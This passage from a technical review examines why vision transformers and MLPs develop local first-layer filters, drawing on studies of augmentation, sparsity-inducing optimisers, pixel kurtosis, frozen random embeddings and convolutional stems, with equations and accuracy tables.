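Twelve million photographs were therefore not enough to produce local filters in this architecture. For the model with six blocks and a width of 1,024, leaving out augmentation during pre-training also lowered the accuracy after fine-tuning, from 91.5% to 69.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 43.0% on CIFAR-100. A similar network trained only on CIFAR-10, with augmentation, reached 75.4%.

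These results fit the idea that shifted copies of images matter. In a plain MLP, each pixel has its own weights, and the order of the pixels makes no difference. A crop moves the content of one pixel to another while the label stays the same, which gives the network information about which pixels are neighbours. But augmentation also reduces overfitting, and Bachmann and colleagues did not publish separate filters for crops and mixup.

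Bachmann and colleagues drew each filter using only the largest of the three colour weights at each pixel. This hides colour contrasts and makes a filter and its negative look unrelated. Even pure noise looks positive on average, since the largest of three independent Gaussian weights has a mean of about 0.85 standard deviations.

Some of the roughness in the filters may be left over from the random starting weights. Training for 800 passes over the data takes about 590,000 steps. At the learning rate and weight decay reported for the scaling experiments, weight decay shrinks the starting weights by less than 1% over that time.

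The first layer also has no nonlinear function directly after it, so the rest of the network can compensate almost completely for a rotation of its outputs, as in a vision transformer. Such a rotation can mix local filters from different parts of the image into filters that are no longer local, so the locality of individual filters must depend partly on the optimiser. Bachmann and colleagues used Lion, which updates each weight according to the sign of an averaged gradient and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones.

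### A sparsity-inducing optimiser

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) tests whether an optimiser can be designed to produce local filters. It starts with a small convolutional network, which has one layer of 9×9 filters with stride 2 followed by two fully connected layers, and removes the network's built-in assumptions step by step. A local version keeps the 9×9 windows but has separate weights at every position. In a fully connected version, every first-layer unit receives all 3,072 numbers of a 32×32 colour image.

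His training method, β-LASSO, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to ordinary gradient descent:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla f(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)\big)$$

After each step, the algorithm sets every weight with $|\theta|<\beta\lambda$ to zero. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls all weights towards zero at the same rate, and the threshold removes those that come close. Neyshabur used $\beta=50$ for the main results.

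| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | gradient descent | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Local, no sharing | gradient descent | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Fully connected | gradient descent | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO | 85.2% | 59.6% | 94.1% |

With ordinary gradient descent, the first-layer filters of the fully connected network were dense, but nearby weights were correlated. With β-LASSO, the filters were sparse and local, like those of the local network, and they skipped pixels within their neighbourhood. Neyshabur suggests that adjacent pixels carry little new information, so skipping some lets a filter cover a larger area with the same number of weights.

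β-LASSO left the first layer with fewer non-zero weights than the local network's first layer has. A local unit has 243 weights and a fully connected unit has 3,072, so β-LASSO removed more than 92% of the fully connected layer's weights.

The method contains no information about pixel positions. It treats every weight the same, and Neyshabur reports that shuffling the pixels does not change its performance. The penalty would be just as small for weights scattered across the image, so something in the training images must favour neighbouring pixels, which may be the photographs or the augmentation. Neyshabur used strong augmentation in all of his runs, so his experiments cannot separate their effects.

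### Local filters need non-Gaussian images

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained local filters without augmentation or a sparsity penalty, on artificial images. They generated smooth random patterns $z$ of 28×28 pixels from a Gaussian distribution with shift-invariant statistics, then computed each pixel as

$$x_{ij}=\frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}$$

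The function $\psi$ levels off for large positive and negative values, and $Z(g)$ keeps the pixel variance at 1. A small gain $g$ leaves the image nearly Gaussian and blurry, while a large gain pushes the pixels towards two extreme values with sharp edges between them. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units had to distinguish images with short-range correlations from those with long-range ones.

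The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its hidden units developed local filters, and the filters of the rest became combinations of waves. With more hidden units, the local filters were spread across the whole image and resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

To measure how concentrated the filters are, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio:

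$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if a filter has a single non-zero weight and $1/n$ if it has $n$ equal non-zero weights. For a filter of 784 Gaussian noise weights, it is about 0.004. The ratio does not measure whether the large weights are adjacent, so one also has to look at the filters.

The decisive control was a set of Gaussian images with exactly the same covariances. The network was only slightly less accurate on these images, but its filters all became combinations of waves, and none were local. Covariances alone therefore do not lead to local filters in this task. Ingrosso and Goldt did not include a control without shift invariance, so they did not show that shift invariance is necessary.

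They explain the difference with a simplified network of one hidden unit. Leaving out the average over the two classes, its weights change according to

$$\dot w_i=a\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j+b\sum_{j,k,l}\Delta T_{ijkl}\,w_jw_kw_l$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix and the factors $a$ and $b$ depend on the unit. $\Delta T$, the fourth-order cumulant, describes relations among groups of four pixels that do not follow from the covariances, and it is zero for Gaussian images. With shift-invariant images, the $C$ term alone leads to a few waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt deleted the $\Delta T$ term from the equation, the weights did not become local at any gain.

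Estimating relations among four pixels takes many more images than estimating covariances. Ingrosso and Goldt found that the main patterns in $\Delta T$ become local only when the dataset is large enough. This could explain why the filters Bachmann and colleagues trained became more local with more data, although nobody has measured $\Delta T$ for those images.

**The sign of the kurtosis.** Lufkin and colleagues worked out which departures from Gaussian statistics matter. For a single unit with a rectifier, they derived an equation for the early part of training:

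$$\frac{2}{\tau}\,\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_1w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w$$

$\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\tau$ sets the time scale, and $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately. If $\varphi$ grows faster than linearly, regions with large weights grow faster than the rest, and the filter becomes local. If it grows more slowly, differences between regions even out, and the filter becomes wave-shaped or flat.

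The shape of $\varphi$ depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of individual pixel values. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution, positive for a distribution with many extreme values, and −2 for pixels that are always +1 or −1. Local filters should form when it is sufficiently negative, but not when it is sufficiently positive. Simulations with 30 random starts per setting matched this prediction. The equation also predicted the exact position of the filter's peak in 26 of 28 runs.

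Non-Gaussian statistics are therefore not enough to produce local filters. Images made by multiplying Gaussian patterns by a random contrast can have extremely high kurtosis, but Lufkin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, networks trained on them learn pure waves. Independent component analysis, by contrast, found local filters even when the excess kurtosis was 7.7. Neural networks with ten hidden units and all weights trainable followed the rule less strictly, and some of their filters stayed wave-like despite negative kurtosis.

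It is unclear where photographs fall relative to the boundary. Evenly distributed pixel values have an excess kurtosis of −1.2, but mixing high-contrast and low-contrast pictures gives a higher kurtosis than either has alone. Lufkin and colleagues used only artificial data. Their filters also had no preferred orientation or phase, so the theory explains why a filter might fade out at the sides but not why it has stripes.

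The theory also needs a nonlinear function directly after the filter, so it applies at most indirectly to the patch embeddings of ViT and Mixer.

If mixup blends two independent images, measured relative to the average image, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, each covariance is multiplied by $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$ and the fourth-order cumulant by $\lambda^4+(1-\lambda)^4$. For an equal blend, these factors are 1/2 and 1/8. Excess kurtosis is the cumulant divided by the squared variance, so it falls to $(1/8)/(1/4)=1/2$ of its original value. Mixup makes images more Gaussian and scales all their covariances equally, which should weaken the tendency towards local filters. If the theory carries over to the plain MLPs of Bachmann and colleagues, the local filters in those networks are more likely due to the crops than to mixup's effect on image statistics. Mixup could still have helped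 by reducing overfitting.

### DINOv2 and DeiT III

The training objective can change the patch embedding even when the photographs stay the same. Nordström et al. trained vision transformers on ImageNet with DeiT III, which learns from category labels, and with DINOv2, which uses no labels. DINOv2 trains the network to give matching outputs for different views of an image and to predict the features of hidden patches. In the first 16 principal components of the embeddings, DINOv2 appeared to produce more high-frequency patterns, while the DeiT III patterns were clearer. High frequencies among the strongest components mean that the DINOv2 embedding gives fine detail more weight.

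The difference persisted in the versions with built-in symmetry, whose filters are grouped into fixed types by how they change when a patch is rotated by 90 degrees or mirrored. One type must stay the same under all eight combinations of rotation and mirroring, and for this type the DeiT III components looked round. The constraint makes round patterns more likely but does not require them, since a square checkerboard can have the same symmetry.

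The two methods also differ in augmentation and other settings, so the objective may not be the only cause. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* includes another comparison of objectives on ImageNet, between category labels and SimCLRv2, which trains a network to recognise different views of the same image. Nakashima and colleagues describe the fractal-trained filters as slightly different from those of both ImageNet models, but do not describe how the two ImageNet models' filters differ from each other.

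No comparable measurements appear to have been published for three other widely used types of model: CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; masked autoencoders, which reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches; and DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Their weights can be downloaded, so anyone could use $W^\top W$ to calculate the filters' energy at each wavelength without training a model. CLIP and DINOv3 learned from much larger collections of web images, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The original masked autoencoder is a better candidate because it was trained on ImageNet with little augmentation beyond crops and flips.

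## Testing whether the network needs these shapes

Training can repeatedly produce filter shapes that the network does not need. Smooth filters can form simply because photographs are smooth, even if rougher ones would work equally well. A vision transformer can also compute the same function with entirely different raw filters, so no particular set is necessary.

Researchers can test for necessity by training a new network in which the layer cannot freely develop its usual weights, and comparing its accuracy with that of the original. There are three ways to do this:

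| Test | Change to the layer | What equal accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | keeps its random starting weights while the rest trains | random weights preserve enough information, and the other layers can learn to use it |
| Replace | a different kind of layer takes its place | another design can do the same job |
| Constrain | trains, but only within a restricted set of weights | this accuracy does not require weights outside the set |

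If a network is just as accurate without these filter shapes, that is evidence that it does not need them. Lower accuracy does not prove that it needs them, because a frozen or replaced layer may also lack capacity or a useful nonlinear function, and the new network may be harder to train. In all three tests, the remaining layers adapt to the change during training, so the results do not show how an existing model uses its filters.

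### Freezing the patch embedding at random values

Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, froze the patch embedding to stabilize training. Their method, MoCo v3, needs no labels. It takes two random crops of every image and trains the network to give similar outputs for crops of the same image and different outputs for crops of different images. To measure accuracy, they then froze all the network's weights and trained only a linear classifier on its output, a procedure called linear probing.

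When they trained ViT-B/16 this way, its accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly and then recovered. Each drop came with a spike in the gradients, which appeared in the patch embedding first and reached the last layers tens of steps later. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped training the patch embedding and left it at its random starting weights. These are the results after 100 passes through ImageNet, with some accuracies worked out from the reported gains:

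| Base learning rate | Learned embedding | Frozen random embedding | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 70.4% | 70.8% | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 72.2% | 72.8% | 0.6 |
| 0.00015 | 71.7% | 73.4% | 1.7 |

The gain was largest at the highest learning rate, where training was least stable. The lowest rate gives the fairest comparison of the filters themselves, because instability matters least there. The gain at that rate was only slightly larger than the 0.1 to 0.3 points by which repeated runs often differed. So random filters were about as good as learned ones in this setting, and most of the benefit came from being able to train at a higher rate.

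Freezing the embedding also helped three other methods that learn from different views of an image. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points with SimCLR and by 1.3 points with BYOL. With SwAV, accuracy rose from 65.8% to 66.4%, because training stayed stable at a higher learning rate.

ViT-B/16 with a frozen random embedding reached 76.5% accuracy after 300 training passes, while a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3 for 800 passes reached 73.8%. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by linear probing, which changes none of the network's weights, so the random filters were still in place. This is a harsher test than Guth and Ménard's, because the frozen filters in their convolutional networks had the usual shapes.

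Freezing a layer does not let a network compute any new functions, so the gain must come from the training process. Limiting the size of the embedding's gradient also helped, but only if the limit was very low, which is close to freezing because a limit of zero would stop all change. Normalising the embedding's weights or outputs did not make training more stable. The frozen networks still became unstable at high enough learning rates, and Chen and colleagues believe the underlying problem affects all layers.

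### What a random embedding preserves

ViT-B/16 has 768 inputs and 768 outputs per patch. If the weights are random numbers from a continuous distribution, the embedding matrix $W$ is invertible with probability 1, because a filter would have to be an exact mixture of the others for the inverse not to exist. The token $y=Wx$ then determines the patch completely:

$$x=W^{-1}y$$

Later layers do not need to compute this inverse, because they can build the filters they need directly from the random ones. Consider a patch of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two arbitrary filters, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Neither is an edge detector, since both only add up brightness. But the next layer can combine their outputs, $y_1=3x_1+x_2$ and $y_2=x_1+2x_2$:

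$$0.6\,y_1-0.8\,y_2=x_1-x_2$$

The query weights of the first attention layer can combine the filters of a frozen random embedding into almost any set of filters over the patch, including edge detectors. The only limits are the number of queries and LayerNorm, which removes one of the 768 directions. The Gabor-like query filters that Graham and colleagues found in DeiT could therefore also form in a network with random raw filters. Chen and colleagues did not display their query filters, so their experiment shows only that the embedding matrix does not need learned shapes. The network as a whole may still need oriented filters.

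An invertible matrix can still pass on some patterns much more weakly than others. In a 768×768 matrix of Gaussian random numbers, the strongest response to a pattern is typically a few thousand times the weakest, so a few patterns nearly disappear. Most differences between patches survive well, however. If the weights have mean zero and variance $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of outputs, then for any given difference $x$ between two patches

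$$\mathbb E\,\|Wx\|^2=\|x\|^2,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{SD}\big(\|Wx\|^2\big)}{\|x\|^2}=\sqrt{\frac2D}$$

With 768 outputs, the standard deviation is about 5%. Patches that differ clearly will almost always have clearly different tokens.

### A small transformer where learning helped

In *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2023), Wang, Gao and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a 5.7-million-parameter model, with MoCo v3. A learned embedding did better than a frozen one, and they found that instability was not the main issue for such a small network. They don't report the frozen version's accuracy, so the size of the difference is unknown.

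Two differences from ViT-B/16 could explain the result:

- **Compression.** ViT-Tiny has only 192 outputs for the 768 inputs of a patch. Any such embedding gives some different patches the same token. Training can choose which differences to lose, while a random embedding loses them blindly.
- **Stability.** The training used 1,024 images per step, compared with 4,096 for ViT-B/16. By the usual rule of scaling the learning rate with the batch, the actual rate was a quarter of the highest one in the table for ViT-B/16. Freezing therefore had less instability to remove.

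Chen and colleagues also trained ViT-S/16 with a frozen random embedding, which compresses 768 inputs to 384 outputs. The model reached 72.5% accuracy after 300 passes over the training data, so training can work even when random filters discard half of the dimensions. They did not report a version with a learned embedding, so the effect of freezing on accuracy is unclear here too.

Testing ViT-Tiny with 8×8-pixel patches would distinguish the two explanations. Each patch would have 8×8×3 = 192 inputs, as many as the embedding has outputs, so a random embedding would no longer compress it. Reducing the images to 112×112 pixels would keep the number of patches at 196. If the learned embedding still did better than the random one, compression could not be the reason.

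### Grafting a transformer onto a ResNet

Graham and colleagues replaced the patch embedding, which is a bigger change than freezing it. They removed the upper stages of a ResNet-50 and put a shortened DeiT-S, the small version of DeiT, on top of the remaining stages. They chose the number of transformer layers in each hybrid to keep the running speed roughly constant, and trained each one for 300 epochs on ImageNet.

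| ResNet stages | Transformer layers | Parameters | Images per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 22.0 million | 966 | 79.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 17.1 million | 995 | 80.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 13.1 million | 1,048 | 80.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 15.1 million | 1,054 | 80.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 25.5 million | 1,254 | 78.4% |

All three hybrids were more accurate than either pure network. The best one had the fewest parameters, so size does not explain its advantage. The hybrids learned about as fast as a convolutional network in the early epochs and about as fast as DeiT-S afterwards. Graham and colleagues suggest that convolutions learn low-level features more efficiently and so give the transformer useful input sooner.

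The experiment changes more than the first layer, so it does not isolate that layer's effect. Each added ResNet stage also brings batch normalisation, rectifiers and more convolutions, while the transformer loses three layers. The hybrids also need a pooling step between the two parts, which reduces the grid to 14×14 by averaging neighbouring values. The results show that a transformer can reach the same accuracy without a 16×16 patch embedding. But the ResNet stages may have learned the same stripes and blobs, so the shapes could still be necessary somewhere in the network.

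Graham and colleagues also tried the reverse replacement in their own architecture, LeViT, which starts with four 3×3 convolutions. Replacing these with a single 16×16 layer lowered the accuracy of a small LeViT from 71.9% to 65.3% after 100 passes through the training data. They attribute the drop to the loss of the convolutions, which compress the 768 numbers in a patch effectively when the network has little capacity. The single layer also lacks the nonlinear functions between the convolutions.

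### Convolutional stems

Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, made a much smaller change than the ResNet grafts. They replaced the patch embedding of a vision transformer with a convolutional stem, a short stack of 3×3 convolutions, most of them with a stride of 2. Batch normalisation and a rectifier follow each one, and a final 1×1 convolution produces the tokens. To keep the amount of computation equal, they removed one transformer layer, except in the largest models. They trained each model for 400 passes through ImageNet:

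| Operations per image | Patch embedding | Convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 billion | 72.3% | 75.3% |
| about 4 billion | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| about 18 billion | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| about 36 billion | 81.8% | 83.2% |

The stem also made training less dependent on the choice of optimiser. For models of 4 billion operations trained for 50 passes through the data, switching from AdamW to stochastic gradient descent raised the error from 27.7% to 33.0% with the patch embedding, but only from 24.0% to 24.7% with the stem. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the patch embedding's large, non-overlapping filters are linked to the difficulty of training vision transformers.

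They also built four intermediate stems, which apply overlapping convolutions and then divide the result into non-overlapping patches. With patches 2, 4, 8 and 16 values wide, the errors were 24.3%, 24.3%, 25.1% and 26.2%. The error rose once patches were wider than 4 values, but even the worst stem did better than the plain patch embedding.

**Convolution without rectifiers.** *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the overlapping windows or the nonlinear functions between the convolutions help, using DeiT-S with a stem of three convolutions and a final patch layer. The table shows the results at a learning rate of 0.001. Warm-up is the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value.

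| Embedding | Warm-up epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One 16×16 linear layer | 20 | 80.0% |
| Three convolutions and a patch layer, all linear | 20 | 80.0% |
| The same with batch normalisation and rectifiers | 20 | 81.7% |
| The same with batch normalisation and rectifiers | 5 | 81.9% |
| One 16×16 layer with batch normalisation and a rectifier | 5 | 79.8% |

The all-linear stem is useful for comparing patch embeddings with convolutional kernels. Several linear convolutions in a row, apart from border effects, are equivalent to one convolution with larger filters. This stem has kernels 7, 3, 3 and 8 wide and strides of 2, 1, 1 and 8, so the width of the combined filter is

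$$1+6+2\cdot2+2\cdot2+7\cdot2=29$$

The stem has a combined stride of 16, so it acts like a patch embedding with 29-pixel-wide windows that overlap by 13 pixels. The overlap alone did not make it more accurate than a patch embedding with separate 16-pixel windows. It may have changed how the filters look, but the paper does not show them.

Adding a rectifier and batch normalisation to an ordinary patch embedding did not improve accuracy either. Xiao and colleagues also found no improvement, with an error of 23.3% after 100 passes, compared with 23.2% without the additions. These results suggest that the benefit comes from several nonlinear steps before the transformer.

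Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the scale factors in batch normalisation. They prove that these factors, together with weight decay, act like a penalty that favours sparse weights in the first attention layer. The proof holds all other weights fixed, so it covers only part of what happens during training.

The two groups got opposite results for the patch layer at the end of the stem. Wang, Wang and colleagues got 81.9% with a stride of 8 in that layer and 81.0% with a stride of 2 in all four layers. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, stride-2 convolutions did better than an 8-wide patch layer. The studies used different kernel sizes, channels and training lengths, so their results don't establish a general rule about the best strides.

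*Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) provides further evidence that overlap is not essential. Its stem, called hMLP, processes each 16×16 patch separately in several steps. When trained on labelled data, models with this stem were about as accurate as models with a convolutional stem. hMLP added 0.8% to the computation of a Base model, compared with 7.5% for the convolutional stem.

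The result also depends on the training objective. BeiT hides patches and trains the network to predict their content. With this method, convolutional stems did not improve on the linear patch embedding, while hMLP gained 0.3 to 0.4 points. Overlapping windows probably leak information about hidden patches into their neighbours, which makes the prediction task easier and less useful for learning.

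Freezing can also help a convolutional stem. When Xiao and colleagues scaled their model up to 72 billion operations, the training error sometimes spiked. They reduced the weight decay and froze a stem already trained in a smaller model. The error was 13.6%, compared with 14.2% for a patch-embedding model of similar size. Training can therefore be stable with frozen filters that are learned rather than random, although the lower weight decay also contributed here.

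These stem comparisons date from 2021 and 2022. Some recent models still use a single linear patch embedding, including Li and He's 2025 diffusion transformers (except the versions with a bottleneck) and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose embedding the AllSpark Team measured in 2026. The accuracy gains from 2021 may not carry over to such models, because their training data and objectives are very different.

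### Replacing token mixing in ResMLP

Some of the weights between patches in ResMLP look like small convolutions. Touvron and colleagues tested whether actual convolutions could replace them in ResMLP-S12, which has 12 layers and 384 channels. They trained each version from scratch and measured accuracy on the usual ImageNet test images and on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images with the same categories.

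| Mixing between patches | Parameters | Operations | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 196×196 matrix | 15.4 million | 3.0 billion | 76.6% | 64.4% |
| 3×3 depthwise convolution | 14.9 million | 2.8 billion | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| 3×3 depth-separable convolution | 16.7 million | 3.2 billion | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| Full 3×3 convolution | 30.8 million | 6.0 billion | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| MLP with a hidden layer | 18.6 million | 4.3 billion | 77.3% | 65.7% |
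| None | 14.9 million | 2.8 billion | 56.5% | 43.1% |

Without mixing, the network processes each patch separately and averages the results at the end. It loses about 20 points, so it needs to exchange information between patches, but this result does not show which kind of exchange it needs.

The depthwise convolution is the most informative replacement because, like the full matrix, it does not combine channels. With it, ResMLP scores 0.3 points lower on ImageNet and 0.2 points higher on ImageNet-V2, so the two versions are practically equal. ResMLP can therefore reach this accuracy without direct connections between distant patches. Each 3×3 layer carries information one patch further in every direction, so after 12 layers information can cross almost the entire 14×14 grid. The depthwise filters have about 41,000 weights in total, compared with about 461,000 for the 12 full matrices.

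However, the depthwise version gives each channel its own filter, whereas ResMLP's channels all share one matrix, and this extra freedom may make up for the loss of long-range weights. A stricter test would use one 3×3 filter per layer, shared by all channels, with the same rescaling as in ResMLP. Liu, Dai and colleagues came closer to this test when they built shift structure into their gMLP language models without any loss of quality, but they did not report the same test for images.

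The full 3×3 convolution is more accurate than the matrix, but it also combines channels and doubles the number of parameters and operations. A deeper ResMLP is more accurate with the same resources. ResMLP-S24, with 24 layers, 30.0 million parameters and 6.0 billion operations, reaches 79.4%. The full convolution's higher accuracy therefore does not show that convolution-like weights are better.

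The original ResMLP may rely on the long-range weights in its trained matrices, even though another network reaches equal accuracy without them. Equal accuracy therefore does not mean that the original behaves like a convolutional network.

### Changing the weights of a trained model

To find out what a particular model relies on, researchers would have to change its trained weights directly. In ResMLP, they could replace each token-mixing matrix with the closest matrix that has shift structure. If accuracy barely changed without retraining, the model would not depend on the deviations from shift structure. As a control, they could add random changes to the original matrices with the same total energy as the deviations they removed.

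In a vision transformer, they could remove selected patterns from all embedding filters at once:

$$W'=W(I-P)$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the patterns to remove, such as all cosine patterns with wavelengths below six pixels. Removing them changes only the pixel side of the matrix, so the result does not depend on the choice of token axes, as it would if researchers deleted individual raw filters. To check whether the type of pattern matters, researchers could remove other patterns that account for the same share of the embedding's response to photographs.

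A drop in accuracy would show that the model depends on the removed patterns, but it could overstate their importance because the later layers were not trained on the altered tokens. Retraining could recover some of the accuracy, as it did for Frija-Altarac and Toews. But it would also let the other layers adapt, so the result would no longer show how the original model used its filters.
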